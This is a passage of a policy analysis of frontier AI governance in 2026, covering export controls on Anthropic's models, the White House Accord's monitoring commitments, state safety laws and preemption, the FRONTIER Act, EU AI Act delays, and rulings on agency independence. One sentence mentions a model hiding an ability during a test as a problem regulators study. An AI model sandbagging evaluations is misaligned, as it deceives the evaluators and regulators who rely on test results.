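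Some critics suspected political capture. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Officials reportedly had no plans to control models with similar abilities, though one told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. But two weeks later the administration also restricted OpenAI, whose chief executive had just sat beside Trump at the G7 summit, and it dropped the order against Anthropic within 18 days. This looks more like haste and bad relations than a plan to destroy the company. But officials who act on secret intelligence cannot disclose it to show that they acted properly.

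### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS can send one without publishing a draft or taking public comments. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

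Lutnick cited two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is hard to apply to an order that also covered Canadians and Germans. Lutnick also did not specify which military uses he meant.

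Both grounds also depend on there being an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out three things that might count as one:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its customers.
- **Dangerous answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was exactly what the two sides disagreed about.
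- **Any use of the model.** This matches what Lutnick ordered, but it has the weakest support. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Critics infer from the bill that existing law does not cover remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the House may also pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers.

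*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, raises a more technical objection. Under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, so the ability to access it is not enough. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer but not the model's weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers (distillation). But the same rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

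Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. On the letter's terms, the critics have the better argument about ordinary users, while Commerce has a reasonable claim over employees who handle the weights. Emergency sanctions would not have been an easy substitute, because the emergency powers statute bars controls on "informational materials". An Anthropic customer with developers in Canada sued before Lutnick withdrew the order.

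### When a request is enough

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI had not planned to limit the launch. It said the government had requested the limit and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI ran further tests, and the public got the models about two weeks later.

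*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House official denied approving the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its two best models in one evening will probably agree to a two-week delay.

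R Street argues that Lutnick's letter created the licensing that Trump's order had ruled out ten days earlier. The letter did not breach section 3(c), which only limits how officials may read that part of the order and does not remove their powers under other laws. Still, a developer that relied on the word "voluntary" would have badly misjudged its position.

A request is also harder to challenge than an order, because nobody has to write down a decision or give reasons for it. The permanent scheme began in much the same way. By 27 July the White House had sent draft standards to the leading developers for comment, but it had published nothing by the end of the month, so the companies could argue over rules that nobody else had seen.

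### What the White House Accord binds anyone to do

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee both. The signatories wrote only that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

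Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. They agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA (2026). The first deadline falls three months after the signing, so the Accord has not been especially quick.

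Of everything the administration did about frontier models between June and December, only one step placed a direct legal duty on a developer:

| Step | Legal force | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14409 | Directs agencies; developers may decline to take part | This president or a later one |
| Letter of 12 June | Bound Anthropic, under threat of penalties, until 30 June | Commerce, which can also reimpose it, or a court |
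| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | Indirect: Commerce may restore the controls if Anthropic breaks them | Commerce and Anthropic, by agreement |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | OpenAI, at the risk of a formal order |
| Accord and December milestones | None | Any company that stops complying |

### Who gets the president's ear

When one person rules, decisions are quick, but access to that person becomes very valuable. Jassy's call is not a clear example of capture, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose money if it suffered, and he told Bessent that other developers' models worried him too. But the call does show how unequal access can be, since an independent researcher with the same findings would not normally speak to the treasury secretary that afternoon.

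Export licences for chips are a clearer case. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and for years the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months to sell the H200, a powerful chip, in China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved customers there buy it.

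*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that the Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or build servers with them, including some companies with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. By 11 May 2026, the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it later halted H200 shipments to China.

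The evidence is suggestive but doesn't fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test. Policy moved towards what Nvidia wanted, and Nvidia plainly intended the change, but it is less certain that Nvidia caused it. Trump had other possible reasons, since he had said that the government would take a quarter of the sales revenue and he was trying to improve relations with Beijing. Lau and colleagues report that Kessler, for the same diplomatic reason, held off adding more than 100 companies to the export blacklist after an interagency committee had approved them for it. People also disagree about whether the sales serve the public interest. Supporters argue that Chinese developers who depend on American chips have less reason to build up a domestic supplier, while opponents say the chips would strengthen China's armed forces.

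Low shipments have limited the harm so far, but they do not excuse the decision, because granting a licence can be wrong even if the buyer never uses it.

Access may also have influenced enforcement. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, after press reports about the company caused an outcry in Congress. House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family affected his decisions, which can't be determined from the licensing records alone.

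### China's standing review

China gives its executive a more regular procedure. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard tells companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. By the end of 2024, the administration had registered 302 services.

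A Chinese developer therefore knows before launch that it needs approval and roughly what officials will look for, whereas Anthropic knew neither on 9 June. But many of the forbidden questions concern politics, starting with anything that might undermine the state or the socialist system, so the review protects those in office as well as the public. The review also exempts models that a company uses only internally, even dangerous ones.

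The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party, and Chinese courts answer to the same party. A developer in China is less likely to lose its model without warning, but if officials refuse to register the model, no one outside the executive is likely to overrule them.

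## Can legislatures make rules that keep up?

A president can impose restrictions on a developer quickly and lift them just as quickly. A statute lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down, so developers and their critics can both plan around it. But a statute can take years to pass.

### What only a legislature can supply

Legislators answer directly to voters, and many voters want them to act on AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

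Legislatures also control public money. One House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. An executive order could not have done the same, because only Congress can appropriate new funds.

Committees can also demand documents and call witnesses, under subpoena if necessary. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the licensing records for Nvidia's Chinese customers public on 19 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

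Finally, a legislature lets people argue publicly about who should bear a risk. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would treat a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that helps millions of customers might meet that standard even if it slightly raised the chance of an attack on people who never use it. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide that those people should accept it. Legislators can at least debate that decision in public, and voters can remove them if they dislike the result.

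### How long the EU AI Act took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use and set strict requirements for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A model that could screen job applicants, write malware and plan a holiday had no single intended use, so it fitted this scheme badly.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, tried to fix the problem while the AI Act was still being negotiated. On 6 December 2022 it added a new title on systems with many possible purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to have prompted the change. But the chatbot's success made general-purpose models a central dispute in later negotiations.

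The European Parliament settled its position in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 51 months after the Commission proposed the Act. The slow pace had one advantage, because if the EU had passed the Commission's draft within a year, the Act would have contained almost nothing about the models that now matter most.

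The duties on high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies worried about that date because they lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a larger package, the Digital Omnibus. Legislators then separated the AI provisions and fast-tracked them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the original proposal for the Act.

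The National Law Review warns companies against reading the Omnibus as a general pause. The Omnibus changed fairly little for frontier AI, because the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office enforces, already applied. It is still discouraging that the EU needed only eight months to postpone its rules, while the standards needed to make them workable, which Parliament could not finish by voting, were incomplete after five years.

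### Floors and ceilings

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but several states have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with a law that adds outside audits. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the three laws as substantially identical on transparency.

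Congress can override such state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The effect depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A federal draft of June 2026 allowed 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours for those that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If the 15 days were a ceiling, New York could no longer enforce its shorter deadline. If they were a floor, developers would still have to report to New York within 72 hours, but the federal deadline would override that of a state that allowed 30 days.

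### The attempts to displace state law

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the first attempt, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. The Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some of their money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports.

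The order did not itself preempt any state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to erase state laws. He is right that an order alone cannot, because preemption has to rest on the Constitution or a law passed by Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission lacked that power too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

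Legal pressure can still sway legislatures when the law is uncertain. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a notice-based version that EPIC considers much weaker. The lawsuits may have hastened that decision, but they cannot fully explain it, because legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025.

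In Utah, the White House intervened while the legislature was still considering a bill. HB 286, written by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and, for popular chatbots, child protection plans. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

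On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia withdrew it but plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so defying the White House on AI does not seem to have hurt him with those voters.

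### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her that the country needed a federal law. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act.

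The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year. In exchange, states would be barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still regulate how people use one. Two industry groups supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, objected to overriding state laws, and the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

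The phrase "specifically regulating" caused much of the trouble, because no existing preemption law uses it and nobody could be sure how a court would interpret it. Bullock would have accepted a law that replaced only the frontier safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois, because their federal replacement was stronger, but he expected courts to read the phrase more broadly. So although he called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, he thought Congress should not pass it as written. Trahan's own office lent some support to his broader reading when it said the draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

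The sponsors spent seven weeks taking comments and then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its duties increase with a company's size, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

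| Developer | Size, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, have an annual compliance audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
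| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also give a licensed verification body continuing access to unredacted records |

The bill's emergency provisions would have changed the dispute over Fable 5. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, and he could renew a final order only after making a new finding. He would have to tell the developer how to get the order lifted and prove his case at a hearing if asked, and the developer could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. The executive could still act quickly, but developers would know the limits in advance.

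The bill leaves most technical detail to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. That should help the law keep up with the technology, but its computing threshold may become outdated. According to the official summary, the under secretary could raise the threshold, with no mention of lowering it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

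Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the companies that use models. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, one of the bill's supporters, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Otherwise, the state rules could disappear while officials were still writing the federal ones.

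On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make Section 9(b) a minimum standard, so state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

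A federal floor is simple to apply to a deadline, since 72 hours is plainly stricter than 15 days. It is harder to apply when a state requires more frequent audits but lets developers keep more of the results secret. Unless Congress names an agency to decide whether such a law is "more protective", a judge will usually decide.

### Fifty experiments or fifty rulebooks

Supporters of state laws often call the states laboratories of democracy, and the frontier laws partly bear this out. The June draft copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word. A weakness in California's rules also emerged when xAI complied by publishing a short framework that described its precautions only in general terms. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality standard for such frameworks.

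But state laws are a poor way to find out which safety rules work. A developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country, so it has good reason to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If it does, nobody can compare a model made under California's rules with the same model made without them. Legislators in Sacramento also end up making decisions for people in Texas, who cannot vote them out.

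Technology companies mostly argue about cost. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warns that states could define AI products differently and that the confusion would hurt small firms most. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those figures cover AI legislation of every kind, whereas a frontier developer currently has three closely related safety laws to follow and can probably meet most of their transparency duties with one set of documents.

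Bullock makes a better case for federal law by arguing that states lack the staff to do the work. For instance, Illinois law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to define the term. Federal agencies have more experience writing detailed rules, more money, and access to national security secrets.

This is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it could set a floor rather than a ceiling. Developers would then face a national minimum, and a state could still respond to a danger that Congress had missed. Fiefia has objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Developers would still have the burden of watching fifty legislatures, but it would be smaller if the national minimum were strong enough that few states wanted to exceed it.

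### What the money bought

Industry lobbyists do not always win in the states. CCIA opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it, but he signed it.

Companies and their owners can also try to change who sits in the legislature. They can fund super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates and must report that spending to the Federal Election Commission. The clearest test so far was in New York, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act as a state assemblyman, ran for the US House.

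Leading the Future, a super PAC whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores. Super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to help him. More than $13 million of that came from a group in a network that Anthropic indirectly funds, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by about 39% to 35%.

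The AI money on Bores's side was more than twice as large as Leading the Future's, which makes it hard to conclude that the group bought the result. The result also does not show that money was useless, because Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, put at least $10 million behind Lasher. That brought the total on Lasher's side to about $18 million, almost equal to the total for Bores. Lasher also had the support of the governor and of the congressman whose seat he was seeking.

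Bores also gained ground during the campaign, trailing by nine points in an April poll but losing by about four. The attacks won him national press coverage and prompted safety groups to spend more on him, so they may have helped him as much as they hurt. Lasher was hardly an ally of the industry. He promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from AI companies on either side.

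The spending may have more effect on other legislators. Transformer compares Leading the Future's strategy with that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and made an example of him. A state legislator who has seen $8 million spent against one assemblyman might well decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Campaign filings would not show that decision, so this kind of influence is very hard to measure.

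### A new majority and its committees

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and be able to issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement. They have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the White House's ties to the industry.

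Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Democrats won't have enough votes to do either on their own. Trahan's floor may therefore please her own party but lose her some of the Republican votes she needs. On 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. The states may well move first, since Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans and gained full control of six more state governments.

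Committees are another obstacle. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. It was split up as a result. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act went to both the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on it after the day it was introduced.

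A select committee on AI could deal with these subjects together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule one out. But Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one in November to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A select committee could build expertise in one place, though lobbyists would have fewer members to persuade. Without one, any chair whose committee has a claim to part of an AI bill can hold up that part.

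## Would an expert regulator do better?

Congress can write the goals into a statute and leave the technical details to a permanent body of specialists, as the FRONTIER Act would do with its new under secretary. Drugs, aviation and nuclear power all have regulators of this kind.

### Why legislatures delegate

The most obvious advantage of an expert regulator is its staff. A member of Congress may vote on farm subsidies, visas and warships in the same week, with perhaps one aide who follows technology. An agency can employ people who spend years on a single problem, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability during a test.

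A regulator's staff can also review trade secrets. A developer would be reluctant to give its training methods to a legislative committee whose members could read them out at a televised hearing. An agency can promise confidentiality more credibly because federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority.

An agency can also revise its own rules without a vote in Congress, for instance by lowering an outdated computing threshold. This advantage is only relative, because agency rulemaking can also be slow. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, took 15 months to issue its ban on non-compete clauses.

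Finally, officials who never face voters can impose a burden today to prevent a harm that might come after the next election. Governments keep central banks independent because politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before a vote. But independence also suits legislators who want to avoid blame, because they can vote for "safe AI" and then attack the agency when it delays a popular model.

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that Congress gives agencies less discretion when the president belongs to the other party. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, so it may hesitate to give his Commerce Department the wide discretion needed to regulate a fast-changing technology.

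### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

Delegation makes the regulator dependent on the industry for information and recruits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how dependent a regulator can become.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to its engineers. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and managed them. An FAA office with about 45 staff supervised the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

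The new aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input, and presented it to the FAA as a small change to an existing system. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know this, and it let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group.

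In its final design, MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) found that Boeing knew about the danger by 2012. In a simulator session that year, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role reported undue pressure.

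Capture explains only part of this. Boeing wanted more delegation and got it, and Congress pushed the FAA to delegate even more through a law that Trump signed 24 days before the first crash. But Boeing's pilots also lied, which can mislead even an honest regulator. The FAA also had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. Flying had also become far safer during the decades of delegation. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf.

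The FAA mistakenly let its own knowledge shrink until it could not tell which delegated task had become dangerous. AI regulators would start in that position, because developers already do most of the testing of their own models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, of which 90 relied on self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party. Most named a test without defining a passing result, whereas the FAA had detailed standards to check Boeing against.

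### Can an American regulator still be independent?

Congress designed the FTC in 1914 to resist presidential pressure. It has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The statute let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and Congress later used the same design for other agencies.

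In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which Chief Justice John Roberts called "a result in search of a rationale", according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The FTC makes rules, sues companies and imposes penalties, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) sets out, so its commissioners use that power and must answer to the president. Otherwise voters could not hold the president responsible for what the commissioners do.

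Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the other two dissenters, called the ruling "egregiously wrong". She objected that six justices had settled one of the oldest debates in American history for everyone else. The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and she wrote that the majority had turned this duty into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

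Roberts has the stronger argument if the only test is whether voters can remove the person in charge. But voters also elected the Congress that protected the commissioners, and his rule does nothing to prevent political capture. If a regulator finds that a model made by a president's ally is unsafe, the president can now dismiss the regulator and appoint someone who disagrees.

On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook* it voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss over alleged mortgage fraud, keep her job while her lawsuit continues. Roberts relied partly on a national tradition of protecting central banking from political interference. A new AI commission would have no such tradition behind it, so Congress could not expect to give it the same protection by copying the Fed's structure.

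Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as long as it does not "foist those agencies upon the President", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. A body that tested models and reported to Congress might qualify, much as the Government Accountability Office audits federal spending. It probably could not license or fine developers, because the Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an official it can remove.

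The FTC's position has already changed. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Gibson Dunn's lawyers expect agency policy to swing more from one president to the next. Still, an expert regulator under presidential control would be better than the White House's improvised handling of Fable 5 if its statute required it to publish draft rules, take comments and give reasons. The president could replace its head, but the replacement would have to follow the same procedure.

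### Who decides what the statute means

Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had taken a different power away from agencies. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since.

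Suppose a law covers any model "trained with more than 10²⁶ operations". A developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to have the model write and check practice answers, which the developer uses to improve it. If writing and checking the answers counts as training, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. If it doesn't, the law may not apply. Before 2024, a court would have accepted any reasonable answer from the regulator. Now a judge decides, perhaps years later, and if the regulator has changed its view because training methods changed, the judge will give its latest view less weight.

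Justice Elena Kagan raised this problem when the Court heard the case. Using a future AI law as her example, she said Congress could hardly foresee the next week in that field, let alone the next decade. In her dissent, she argued that agencies are better placed than judges to fill such gaps.

The majority answered that interpreting statutes is the judges' job, and that *Chevron* had let agencies change the law's meaning at will. That answer is stronger after *Slaughter*, because a president who controls the regulator might otherwise have it reinterpret a word in a safety law to loosen the law for his friends or stretch it to catch a critic.

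*Loper Bright* also leaves regulators more discretion than some of its critics suggest. Courts still tend to defer to agencies on factual questions, such as whether a model can give useful help with a cyberattack. Congress can also expressly tell an agency to define a term. An AI statute should therefore specify who decides what counts as training, and within what limits.

The limits matter because some justices distrust broad grants of power. In his *Slaughter* concurrence, Neil Gorsuch observed that the president now controls the agencies' legislative and judicial powers as well as their executive ones. He wants the Court to return the legislative powers to Congress and the judicial powers to the courts, partly through the nondelegation doctrine, which restricts how much lawmaking Congress can hand over. If Congress told a regulator only to "make AI safe," the statute would be easy to challenge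 under that doctrine.

### Three bodies with very different powers

The United States, the UK and the EU each have a public body that specialises in frontier AI, but only the EU's can force a developer to do anything.

| | US center (CAISI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Tests models that developers share voluntarily | Tests models that developers choose to submit | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and seek fines |
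| Staff | Small; no permanent director since July 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, by its own count in 2025 | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Budget | $10 million a year | About eight times the US center's | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Independence | Unit of the Commerce Department; some staff report to the White House | Part of a government department, with no statutory mandate | Part of the European Commission |

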